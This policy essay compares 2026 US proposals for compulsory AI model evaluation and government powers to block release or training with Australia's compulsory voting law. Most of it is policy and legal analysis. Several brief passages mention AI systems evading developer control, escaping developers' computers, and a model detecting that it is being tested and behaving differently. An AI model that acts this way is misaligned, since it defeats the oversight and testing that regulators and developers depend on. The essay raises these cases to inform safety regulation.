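OpenAI's blueprint left out a power to block release, but eight days after its publication Anthropic proposed one in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Officials could stop or discourage the release of any model that seriously threatened to cause a catastrophe. Civil penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

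Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described these ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time. Anthropic also wanted safeguards against misuse of the power to block release, and suggested that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models and evaluators improved.

By September, Senate leaders were considering a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published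 a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, was far more cautious than its June proposal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

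A high threshold makes sense if a veto's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only for large harms, as in the example above. The word "imminent" is harder to defend. An evaluation can show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but it usually can't show that anyone is about to try. If courts read the word strictly, the government might be unable to block a release until someone tried to make such a weapon.

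The draft would also leave it to the government to go to court. Hashim explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal judge and make its own case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Under the Senate negotiators' draft, the company would have to bring the challenge. This difference could matter more than the wording of the threshold, because a case about an AI model may take longer than the model stays at the frontier.

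The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the worked example, this would be like counting the $200 million cost of a needless hold and leaving out the damage a dangerous model would do. A judge would be very unlikely to ignore that damage, since the government would have to prove a grave risk to get an order. But the instruction would still favor release.

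The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language overriding state law was not precise enough and the company would revise it. A spokesperson had told Politico that the bill represented the June proposals, which shows how much a general promise of "authority to block" leaves undecided.

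In November, Anthropic's chief executive called for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A power over training could prevent dangers that arise before release, such as a model escaping from its developer's computers. But officials would have to use it before anyone could test the finished model, so they would rely on earlier models and forecasts, which are weaker evidence.

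### The bills of December 2026

The three main bills before Congress in December differ in how they would use evaluations. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

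*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan for the SAFE AI Act in November and promised "strong government oversight and due process." In the announcement, Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said that companies should be able to show they had done their homework before wide release. A rule that only required companies to submit evaluations would also fit that description, but the SAFE AI Act adds the power to act if that work is poor.

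The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, the government could block a model but would lack the new evaluations that should inform that decision, so it would have to rely on voluntary tests, whistleblowers or harm that had already happened. A submission-only rule does roughly the reverse, giving officials the evidence but no power to act on it.

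The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, and the FRONTIER Act both leave the testing to private evaluators. Under MONITOR's licensing system, a missed deadline would not count as permission. FRONTIER sets no binding safety standards, so officials can use their judgment while the tests are still poor. But without such standards, developers have less warning of what will count as dangerous, and courts have less to check a decision against.

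| Proposal | What the government could do | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Block or deter deployment | Significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Block a release, subject to challenge in court | The government judges the model unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Ask a federal court to block a release or use | Imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
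| Amodei's plan, November | Block training | The training is too risky |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Block a model | The model is dangerous, with no binding standards to define this |
| MONITOR Act | Withhold approval, without which release is unlawful | Every covered release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Block a release, or halt a model in an emergency | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; separate government standards also apply |

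Congress could also give the government power to withdraw models after release. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

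A power to order a shutdown after release would combine well with a rule that requires evaluation but no particular result. Officials would know from the evaluation what to watch for, and they could wait for evidence from real use before acting, which should reduce false alarms. But a shutdown order would come too late to stop an attack that takes a few hours, and it would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

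### Whether submission-only rules grow into vetoes

A developer willing to accept compulsory evaluation might still oppose it for fear that it would lead to a power to block release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives some reason for this fear. Under the text introduced in the U.S. Congress, the testing program is meant to provide data for federal oversight, which could come to include licensing. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a sympathetic commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that even nationalization is among the options for dealing with superintelligence.

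The FRONTIER Act has already become stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the act began as part of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in which federal model testing was voluntary. The July bill combined compulsory private assessments with a power to suspend models in an emergency, and the revised version has a broader power to block dangerous models. None of these texts became law, so the results of compulsory evaluations cannot have caused the change. The summer's hacking incidents are a more likely cause. The voluntary reviews under the June executive order also became close to licensing, in about six months, without a law that only required developers to submit models for evaluation.

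A duty to produce information does not necessarily turn into a power to act on it. Some AI proposals have moved away from a power to block release. CSIS describes how interest in licensing in 2023 gave way to laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI went from advocating licensing to proposing a rule without a veto, and Anthropic's October draft was weaker than its June framework. Outside AI, the National Environmental Policy Act has not turned into a ban on harmful projects in more than 50 years.

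A law that only requires developers to submit models for evaluation would nevertheless make a veto over release easier to add. The government would already have trained evaluators, secure computers and a legal definition of the models covered, so Congress could add the veto with a short amendment. Evaluators' reports would also show how often developers had ignored serious warnings, and the more they had ignored, the stronger the case for a veto would be. Developers that want to avoid one would therefore have a reason to take the findings seriously, and might heed a larger share of true alarms than they would under publicity and liability alone.

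If Congress added a power to block releases after seeing such a record, it would be doing what a trial period is for, and developers would have little reason to complain that they had been tricked. They would have a better complaint if officials turned recommendations into orders without a vote in Congress, for example by hinting that a company that ignored them would lose government contracts or face export controls. Congress could make this harder by requiring officials to put any request to delay a release in writing, state the legal authority for it and publish it within a fixed time.

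## Compulsory voting: attendance is required, the choice is free

Compulsory voting is the most familiar law that requires people to take part but doesn't require a particular result. *Compulsory voting, political legitimacy and public reason in Australian democracy* (Bonotti, 2024) reports that around 20 to 30 countries have such a law. Australia enforces its law, and its judges have had to explain how a duty to vote can leave voters free. A submission-only rule is based on the same idea as their explanation.

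### The Australian law

Australia's parliament made voting compulsory in 1924, after nine federal elections at which it was voluntary. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Compulsory voting in Australia* (2006) attributes the change mainly to a fall in turnout, from more than 71% in 1919 to about 59% in 1922. Turnout was 91% at the 1925 election, the first under the new law.

Australia's *Commonwealth Electoral Act 1924* made it the duty of every elector "to record his vote at each election." After polling day, officials had to list the people who had not voted and write to each for an explanation. Anyone who had no "valid and sufficient reason," gave a false one or failed to reply could be fined up to £2.

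The procedure has changed little. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral Backgrounder* (2025) explains that an apparent non-voter gets a notice and can reply that he did vote, give a reason for not voting, or pay A$20. If he does none of these, the Commission may prosecute, and a court can impose a larger fine and costs. Someone who then refuses to pay the court may have to do community service or spend a short time in jail.

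Officials accept illness, accidents and emergencies as reasons for not voting. The law also excuses anyone who believes they have a religious duty not to vote, but it doesn't excuse other conscientious objectors. In 2018 a New South Wales judge said it was hard to see how compulsory voting could survive if any moral framework were a valid excuse. Australians living overseas, working in Antarctica or without a fixed address may vote but do not have to.

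Few non-voters pay anything. *Sticks, Carrots, Donkey Votes, and True Choice* (Swenson 2007), which argues for repeal, reports that about half a million people failed to vote in the 1993 election and 94% of them gave an acceptable reason. Another 23,320 paid the A$20 penalty immediately, 4,412 went to court and 41 went to jail. Melissa Manson spent a day in jail in 1999 because she refused on principle to pay her fines for missing two elections. She had thought none of the candidates worth voting for.

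### What the law requires and what officials can enforce

Australian law requires electors to vote. The Australian Electoral Commission interprets this as attending, taking a ballot paper, marking it in private and putting it in the box, and rejects the common claim that electors only have to turn up and have their names crossed off. But officials can enforce only attendance and the taking of a ballot paper, because the ballot is secret and they can't tell who put in a blank one.

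It is less clear whether handing in a blank ballot is illegal. In *Faderson v Bridger* (1971), Chief Justice Garfield Barwick described voting as attending, accepting the ballot paper, marking it and putting it in the box, but added that failing to mark it validly is no offence. Swenson concludes that a blank ballot would be lawful too, while the Commission counts marking the paper as part of the duty. A judge in the Australian Capital Territory mentioned both readings in 1981 without choosing between them. The question makes no practical difference to the voter, because nobody can trace the ballot to him.

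In Australia's 2025 federal election, 90.7% of enrolled voters turned out, and 5.6% of ballots for the House of Representatives were invalid, or "informal," according to the Parliament of Australia's *2025 Australian Federal Election*. The informal rate ranged from 2% to 17% across electoral divisions. The Australian Electoral Commission counted 919,512 informal House ballots. Its *Participation in the 2025 federal election* reports that 98.2% of eligible people were enrolled, so about 84% of eligible Australians cast a valid vote for the House.

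Most informal ballots are probably mistakes. Australian voters have to number the House candidates in order of preference, which is easy to get wrong. The Commission sorted the informal ballots from 2001 and found that 64% had only a single number, an incomplete sequence, or ticks and crosses. Another 22% were blank, and 6% had a slogan or other mark but no usable numbers. Informal ballots made up 4.8% of the total that year, so at most about 1.3% of voters seem to have protested in either of these two ways, and some of the blanks may also have been mistakes.

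### Choosing among candidates one rejects

Australia's High Court first considered the compulsory voting law in *Judd v McKeon* (1926). Ernest Judd, a member of the Socialist Labour Party, had not voted in the 1925 Senate election. He said this was because every candidate supported capitalism and his own party could no longer afford the deposits needed to run. A magistrate fined him 10 shillings. Judd's lawyer argued that the constitution referred to "choosing" senators, that choosing was voluntary, and that a right to vote implied a right not to.

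All six judges upheld the law. Three wrote jointly that to choose means only to select from what is available, even if one wants none of it. Their example, from the Oxford Dictionary, was a condemned man who gets to choose how he will die. Justice Isaac Isaacs gave a more appealing reason, that the state can compel someone to carry out a public duty and still leave him "freedom of action in the course of performing it." For example, a court can order a tribunal to decide a case without telling it what to decide.

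Five of the six also rejected Judd's excuse. Isaacs reasoned that if disliking all the candidates were a valid excuse, compulsory voting would be practically impossible. Justice Henry Higgins disagreed. Voters had to rank the candidates, and he thought this would force a man with no preference to lie. He compared such a voter to John the Baptist being made to say whether he preferred Herod or Herodias.

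Barwick answered this in *Faderson* by reasoning that a voter need not like any of the candidates to mark which of them he would rather have, given that somebody will represent him. This works for a voter who thinks one candidate slightly less bad than the others, but not for one who is indifferent. In the 1981 case, a man had moved to Canberra just over a week before an election with 24 candidates and knew nothing about any of them. The judge held that he still had to vote, but that the law did not oblige him to express his true preference. Twomey, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Sydney, has asked whether it is democratic to make a voter lie by ranking candidates he rejects. In practice he can avoid lying by leaving the paper blank, because the ballot is secret, and that secrecy meets Higgins's objection better than anything the judges said.

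Isaacs's principle is sound, but it shows only that a compulsory duty can leave people a free choice, not that the state is justified in imposing the duty.

### Arguments for making people vote

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the most influential modern argument for compulsory voting in 1997, when he called unequal turnout democracy's unresolved dilemma. When turnout is low, nonvoters are disproportionately poor and less educated, so politicians have less reason to care about them. *Is Compulsory Voting Justified?* (Lever, 2009) sets out Lijphart's case before criticizing it. In Britain, the turnout gap between the top and bottom quarters of earners grew from 7% in the 1960s to around 13% in 2005. Compulsion narrows such gaps quickly because it brings nearly everyone to the polls.

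Lever replies that age predicts voting better than income does, and that Sweden, Norway and Finland became model social democracies without compulsory voting. The Nordic examples show that a country can look after its poor without making them vote, but not that compulsion would fail to help in a country where the poor have little influence. Lever makes a better objection in her later article, *Compulsory Voting* (2010), where she argues that citizens have no duty to promote their own interests. The law looks paternalistic if its purpose is to help poor people by making them vote.

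The political theorist Lisa Hill, a leading defender of the Australian system, answers this. Suppose 5,000 people in a poor district want a bus service, and each would gladly vote for it if the others did. Each expects the others to stay home, so nobody votes. A law that brings them all to the polls helps them do what they already wanted. Bonotti notes that richer citizens need such a law less because they have the money and contacts to organize. The argument doesn't apply to the people the law actually coerces, who would rather stay home whatever their neighbors did.

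Other defenders say that non-voters are free riders who enjoy democracy while leaving the work to others. Lever points out that this fits badly with Lijphart's argument, which treats non-voters as victims of the system rather than people exploiting it. Some non-voters may be victims and others free riders, but a fine is a crude way of dealing with both.

All these arguments face the objection that voting is only one way of taking part in politics, so they could equally justify making people join a party or write to their representatives. Emilee Booth Chapman, in *The Distinctive Value of Elections and the Case for Compulsory Voting* (2019), answers that an election is the one time a democracy tries to hear from everybody at once. Citizens who know they will have to vote have reason to see themselves as political agents. Candidates get an attentive audience, and officials are regularly reminded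 that they answer to the whole public, not just the people who complain loudest.

Chapman adds that people already think of voting as special. In 37 of the 40 countries in a 2004 survey, more than half of respondents ranked voting in every election in the top two of seven grades of importance for a good citizen. Keeping watch on the government had the same support in only 22 countries. This makes it less arbitrary to single out voting, though a widespread belief in a duty does not prove that the state should enforce it.

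Defenders also say the burden is slight. Hill puts the cost of voting in Australia at about A$5 per person, and the country holds a federal election roughly every three years. Inside the booth, voters can choose anyone or no one. The burden can be much heavier elsewhere. Lever reports that under Belgian law someone who misses four votes in 15 years can lose the right to vote for ten, although officials rarely enforce this, and that Italy could refuse non-voters places in state childcare. The argument therefore supports the Australian penalties but not compulsory voting in general.

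### The right to stay away

Lever's main objection is that people have a nontrivial right to abstain. Governments exist for the benefit of citizens, so citizens do not owe them support or legitimacy. Legislators can have a duty to vote because they hold power over others, but ordinary citizens do not. Abstaining also lets timid or unpopular people protest in a way that feels safe to them.

The usual reply is that the law compels only attendance, so a voter can still abstain by leaving the ballot blank. Lever thinks this reply defeats itself, because voting is what matters to democracy, and a law that requires only attendance makes people go to the polls for no good reason. A law that required an actual vote would serve a purpose, but it would also violate the right to abstain.

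The Australian figures largely resolve this dilemma. Nearly everyone who attends casts a valid vote, and the few who object can refuse without anyone knowing. The government gets most of the benefit of a duty to vote while enforcing only a duty to attend. Lever concedes that people required to attend will probably vote, but she denies that this justifies the requirement. Whether it does depends on how much good the extra votes do.

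Some people object even to attending, because going to the polls can look like accepting the state that holds the election. In 1992 Australia prosecuted Michael Mansell, an Aboriginal lawyer, for not voting. Swenson quotes him as saying he was "a member of the aboriginal nation and not the Australian one." He could have handed in a blank ballot, but that would still have meant taking part as an Australian elector.

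Chapman's best reply is that if everyone has to attend, nobody can take a full polling station as a sign that people are content. She also cites the political scientist Sarah Birch, who found that citizens of countries with compulsory voting are more inclined to protest, which suggests that they do not feel they have consented by voting. This addresses what other people might infer from Mansell's attendance, but he also objected to the act itself. Australia excuses people whose religion forbids voting, and it could probably excuse the few who reject its authority over them without much effect on turnout, but it would be hard to tell them apart from people who would just rather stay home. In the United States, the objection would also raise a constitutional question about compelled speech.

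### Whether turnout is worth coercion

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that coercion is presumptively wrong, so opponents of compulsory voting only have to cast strong doubt on its benefits. He sees plenty of reason for doubt, because non-voters know less about politics than voters do and may not vote in their own interests. Chapman replies that a voluntary system also needs justifying, since every citizen lives under coercive laws made by whoever gets elected. If compulsory voting spreads influence over those laws more evenly, it may leave people freer overall. That is a fair objection to treating voluntary voting as the neutral default, but it works only if compulsory voting has the benefits claimed for it.

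Brennan also argues that a lottery could make the electorate more representative without compelling everyone. Suppose officials drew 20,000 voters at random from 200 million. Each citizen's chance of selection would be 1 in 10,000 per election, or about 1 in 500 over a lifetime of 20 presidential elections. The sample would be remarkably accurate. In a close race, the margin of error on a candidate's share would be about

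1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

A lottery would therefore pick the same winner as a full election unless the race was very close. But the people drawn would have to vote, because if they could decline, the poor and less educated would probably do so more often, and the bias would return. The lottery would then itself be a form of compulsory voting, though for very few people. Chapman objects that the other 499 in every 500 citizens would never vote for a president and would have little reason to think of public business as theirs. If all that matters is an accurate picture of public opinion, few methods would do better than Brennan's lottery. Chapman's argument for elections is the main reason to reject it, and Brennan prefers voluntary voting to both the lottery and compulsory voting.

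Milder measures are more practical than compulsion. Chapman reports that making voting more convenient usually raises turnout by only a few percentage points and seldom attracts people from underrepresented groups. Sunday voting and automatic registration raise it more, but less than compulsion, which often adds 15 points or more. A country with small gaps in turnout might reasonably try the milder measures first.

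### Jury service as a precedent

Defenders of compulsory voting often point out that democracies already make people serve on juries. The law professor Ilya Somin rejects the comparison in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why mandatory jury service is a poor justification for mandatory voting*. Jurors have good reason to pay attention, because they decide a single case after hearing evidence from both sides, and one juror can change the result. Voters, by contrast, have to judge a vast range of policies, don't have to listen to the arguments, and almost never decide an election with one vote. Somin also thinks jury service should be voluntary and paid at market rates, which would end its use as a precedent for compulsory voting.

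Lever adds that we owe jury service to defendants, who are entitled to a jury of their peers. Volunteers would make up skewed juries, so the state has to compel people to serve. But this makes jury service and voting look more alike, because Lijphart's complaint about voluntary elections is that they produce a skewed electorate. The jury comparison therefore shows that a representative body can be worth some compulsion, but not that forced voters will be as attentive as jurors.

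### What compulsory voting has changed

Australian states made voting compulsory in different years, from Queensland in 1915 to South Australia in 1942, so Anthony Fowler (2013) could compare changes in states that had just adopted the law with changes elsewhere at the same time. He found that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points. Queensland's conservative government, which lost the 1915 election, had hoped the law would reduce Labor's share because it worried that Labor was better at getting its supporters to the polls.

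Fowler also compared Australia with other wealthy democracies and found that Australia's pension spending rose after the national law took effect. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of states, because only one country adopted the law and something else in Australia might have raised pension spending.

Michael Bechtel, Dominik Hangartner and Lukas Schmid (2016) compared national referendum results in the Swiss canton of Vaud, which fined non-voters from the 1920s until 1948, with those in other cantons. Compulsory voting increased support for left-wing positions by up to 20 percentage points, which suggests that the people who had been staying home wanted different policies from those who already voted.

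In Austria, however, compulsory voting seems to have changed little except turnout. Mitchell Hoffman, Gianmarco León and María Lombardi (2017) examined state and national elections from 1949 to 2010, during which Austria's nine states changed their voting laws at different times. They found that compulsory voting with weakly enforced fines raised turnout by about 10 percentage points, but found no evidence that it affected election results or the amount or composition of government spending. The people it brought to the polls tended to have little interest in politics, little information and no party loyalty.

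One likely explanation for the difference is that the Australian and Swiss laws brought in many working-class voters when class largely decided how people voted. The additional Austrian voters were fewer and had no strong common preference. If this explanation is right, a country that adopted compulsory voting today might get a result closer to Austria's. The Electoral Commission's 2006 paper reported an apparent consensus that Australia's previous four elections would have had the same winners under voluntary voting.

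The evidence on whether compulsory voting makes people better informed is mixed. Most comparisons between countries find no effect, though countries differ in so many ways that these comparisons could easily miss one. Chapman cites a field experiment in California in which Victoria Shineman offered some people money to vote. Those people later did better on a test of political information than people who got no offer, even though the payment did not depend on the test. This result is encouraging, but a reward may not work the same way as a fine.

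### A general test for compulsory participation

The debate suggests five questions about any law that compels people to take part but leaves the result to them: how important the aim is, whether taking part serves it, how heavy the burden is, whether people who object can be excused, and whether a milder measure would be enough.

New Zealand and several American states require anyone applying for a driver's license to say whether they are willing to donate their organs after death. Applicants can say yes or no, but they can't get a license without answering. *Mandated Choice Policies* (Thaysen and Albertsen, 2021) compares this rule with compulsory voting.

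| Question | Compulsory voting in Australia | Donor question in New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| How important is the aim? | More equal political influence | Saving lives |
| Does taking part serve it? | Usually, since most people who attend cast a valid vote | Only if the person says yes and the family agrees |
| How heavy is the burden? | A trip to the polls, or A$20 | One question on a form, but no license without an answer |
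| Is there a way out? | A blank ballot or a religious exemption | Answering no |
| Would something milder do? | Easier voting raises turnout, but by less | Officials could ask without insisting on an answer |

Thaysen and Albertsen conclude that compulsion is easier to justify for donor registration than for voting, mainly because saving lives is a more important aim. But losing a driver's license is a much heavier penalty than the A$20 fine for not voting, and it falls hardest on rural people who can't get around without a car. Thaysen and Albertsen suggest putting the donor question on tax returns instead, which would spread the burden more evenly.

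The donor rule can reduce donations, in which case the importance of its aim does little to justify it. When someone dies without having recorded a choice, the family can usually still agree to donation, but a recorded "no" normally rules it out. If families agreed in half of the cases where no choice was recorded, requiring an answer would increase donations only if more than half of the people who would otherwise have stayed silent said yes. That share would have to be higher still if families could also overrule a yes.

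Thaysen and Albertsen also point out that supporters of such a law must show why the state may force people to take part but should not force the result it wants. The second point is easy to defend for voting, because an election in which the government dictated the votes would be worthless. It is harder for organ donation, since if saving lives justifies making people answer, it might seem to justify making them donate. The most convincing reply is that people have a right to control what happens to their bodies. Supporters of a submission-only rule for AI need a reply of their own, because acting on a model's test results would not defeat the purpose of testing it.

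## How developers' incentives differ from voters'

Political theorists have compared compulsory voting with jury service and organ donor registration, but comparing it with AI evaluation is not an established position in the literature. The analogy holds only as far as developers resemble voters. One way to test it is to ask what each gains or loses by not taking part.

### Why a citizen stays home

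In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook described the decision to vote with the formula

R = pB − C + D.

R is the citizen's net reward for voting, and she votes if it is positive. B is how much better off she would be if her preferred candidate won, and p is the chance that her vote decides the election. C is the cost of voting, mostly her time. D is the satisfaction she gets from voting, whoever wins, such as the feeling of having done her duty.

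*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated p, the chance that one vote decides the election, from polls a week before the 2008 US presidential election. It averaged about 1 in 60 million, but was about 1 in 10 million in Colorado and the three other states where a vote mattered most. Suppose a Colorado voter would be $5,000 better off under her candidate, and voting takes $15 worth of her time. Her expected gain from changing the result, pB, is $5,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or a twentieth of a cent, so she will vote only if D, the value she places on voting itself, is at least about $15.

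The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. If her candidate would be worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, the total is $33 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of securing it is worth $3,300. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Toby Ord argues that this reasoning applies widely. In a contested election without an electoral college, the chance that one vote is decisive can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters, so as the electorate grows, the benefit to society rises about as fast as that chance falls. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) adds that a vote with a high expected value does equally large expected harm if the voter picks the worse candidate.

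A citizen who stays home has usually decided that voting isn't worth the trouble, and a small penalty can change her mind. Chapman reports that only about one in four Australian non-voters pays the A$20 fine, so the expected penalty is about A$5, which is also Hill's estimate of what it costs to vote. In a 1996 survey that Chapman cites, 87% of Australians said they would probably or definitely vote even if the law did not require it.

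### Why a developer stays away

We can write a developer's decision to submit a model in a similar way. Let S be what it expects to save by finding flaws early, C the cost of the evaluation, including the delay, q the chance of an embarrassing finding, and L the loss if that finding becomes public. Submitting pays if

S − C − qL > 0.

Suppose S is $80 million, C is $55 million and L is $1 billion. A developer whose own tests suggest that q is 1% gains $15 million by submitting, while one that puts q at 10% loses $75 million. The developers with the most to worry about therefore don't submit, as disclosure theory predicts. The voter's formula has no term like qL, because she reveals nothing by voting.

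A developer that skips an evaluation isn't necessarily hiding something. If a rival were about to release a better model, the delay might raise C to $105 million, and even a developer certain of a good result would skip it. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. A company might refuse because of its schedule, a dispute over terms or fear of the findings, and outsiders can seldom tell which.

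Compulsion removes whatever people could have learned from a refusal. For voting this is a small loss, because turnout is hard to interpret. Chapman points out that people often attribute low turnout to apathy, while anger or fear can produce high turnout. A developer's willingness to submit a model is probably more informative, but a compulsory evaluation replaces that signal with a test result, which is better evidence. On this point the case for compulsion is stronger for developers than for voters.

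Developers have more at stake than voters, which makes a submission-only rule harder to justify than compulsory voting. Chapman defends compulsory voting provided that the penalties are mild and the burden minor. In the example, a fine would have to exceed $75 million to get the developer that puts q at 10% to submit its model. At $1 million a day, the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the fine would reach that amount after 75 days. Supporters of a submission-only rule can't claim to ask for very little, so they need an aim important enough to justify a heavy penalty.

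### Who bears the harm

Defenders of compulsory voting can hardly justify it as a way to prevent harm to other people, because one citizen's absence almost never changes anything. The usual complaint about a nonvoter is that she free-rides on people who vote, and Thaysen and Albertsen note that using coercion to stop free-riding is more controversial than using it to prevent harm to others.

A developer can harm people who have never dealt with it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that this happened in the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluation before release would have come too late to prevent that attack, but a released model could harm outsiders in the same way.

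Thaysen and Albertsen also object that compulsory voting puts the burden on the wrong people. If politicians neglect the poor, the politicians are failing in their duty, yet the law coerces the poor in order to make politicians behave better. A duty to submit AI models for evaluation falls on the companies that create the risk, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

They also argue that a law is harder to justify when its benefit depends on further free choices after people have complied, which counts against both laws. For compulsory voting to have its benefit, a reluctant voter must cast a valid vote for a party that would help people like her, and the politicians she elects must act. For mandatory evaluation to have its benefit, a developer that receives a bad report must decide to repair the model or hold it back. If the law included a power to block releases, the benefit would no longer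 depend on the developer's decision, so the objection applies specifically to rules that require only submission to evaluation.

### Whether a developer can cast a blank ballot

Thaysen and Albertsen call a law of this type "pure" if every permitted choice serves its purpose. A law requiring parents to name their children is pure because any name serves that purpose. Compulsory voting is impure if its purpose is political equality, because casting a blank ballot doesn't promote equality.

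If the purpose of a submission-only rule is to find out what frontier models can do, developers' compliance is almost enough to achieve it, because testing a reluctant developer's model yields as much information as testing an eager one's. Compliance is not enough to prevent harm, because a developer may still release the model unchanged after testing.

A developer could try to spoil the evaluation by handing over a weaker version of the model or by delaying past the evaluator's deadline. These tactics are the closest equivalents of a blank ballot, but no secrecy rule protects them, and a statute can punish them. The model could also spoil the result by recognizing that it is being tested and behaving differently, without anyone at the company intending it.

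The blank ballot also gives people who object to voting a way out. Developers would have no equivalent once they submitted a model, but they could avoid the duty by not releasing one, while citizens can't easily stop being citizens. New Zealand's donor question is similar, since people can avoid it by not applying for a driver's license. Thaysen and Albertsen criticize that arrangement because refusing to answer has nothing to do with driving. The penalty fits better for AI, since a developer that refuses an evaluation loses the right to release the unevaluated model.

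### Two meanings of a free outcome

Compulsory voting laws and mandatory evaluation laws both leave the outcome "unconstrained," but in different senses. A voter can choose freely because the law recognizes no correct vote, no official may judge hers, and the secret ballot stops anyone from rewarding or punishing her for it. A developer's result is a measurement, which may be accurate or mistaken, so the developer does not choose it. The developer is free to decide afterwards whether to release the model.

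A developer's decision whether to release a model is also more exposed to pressure than a vote. Thaysen and Albertsen hold that a law that makes people choose must not make one permitted choice more burdensome than another. Australia's compulsory voting meets this condition, since voting takes the same effort whichever candidate one prefers. OpenAI's blueprint does not, because publication makes releasing a model more burdensome after a bad report than after a good one. This pressure is deliberate, and it is much of the reason to expect the rule to work. A supporter therefore can't promise developers the freedom voters have and also rely on publicity to change what they do. Keeping the findings confidential would make the release decision more like a secret vote, but it would also remove most of the pressure to act on them.

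Officials can also pressure developers, as the White House did when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. An official could not make a similar request of a voter without knowing how she planned to vote.

Elections keep individual ballots secret to protect citizens from officials, but they publish their rules and totals. The secret ballot therefore doesn't justify keeping the rules for AI testing secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to give a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, key documents about the voluntary framework. The two sides had reached an agreement in September after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. Withholding documents like these protects officials from scrutiny.

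The reasons for leaving the choice to voters and to developers also differ. Dictating votes would defeat the purpose of an election, so a citizen's freedom to vote as she likes should be permanent. The best reason to leave release decisions to developers is that evaluators can't yet reliably tell dangerous models from safe ones. A developer's freedom to ignore a serious finding is therefore only provisional.

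### Binding everyone at once

A duty to vote and a duty to evaluate models can both solve a collective action problem, in which people would all gain if everyone took part but have little reason to do so alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hill's description of compulsory voting as a "coordination necessity" for strangers who cannot communicate. In her bus service example, a believable promise from the neighbors would be enough to solve the problem.

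Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so their chief executives can easily talk to one another. But when developers are racing, each may earn more by skipping the evaluation, even if it knows the others will run it. A promise to run it then means little without enforcement, so the argument for a law is stronger for developers than for Hill's residents.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can weaken a voluntary commitment. The company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but it replaced that policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing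 development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." A pause costs far more than an evaluation, so a promise to submit models for evaluation might last longer. Still, a developer's sense of duty would often have to be worth tens of millions of dollars to make it keep that promise, while one worth $15 can get a citizen to vote.

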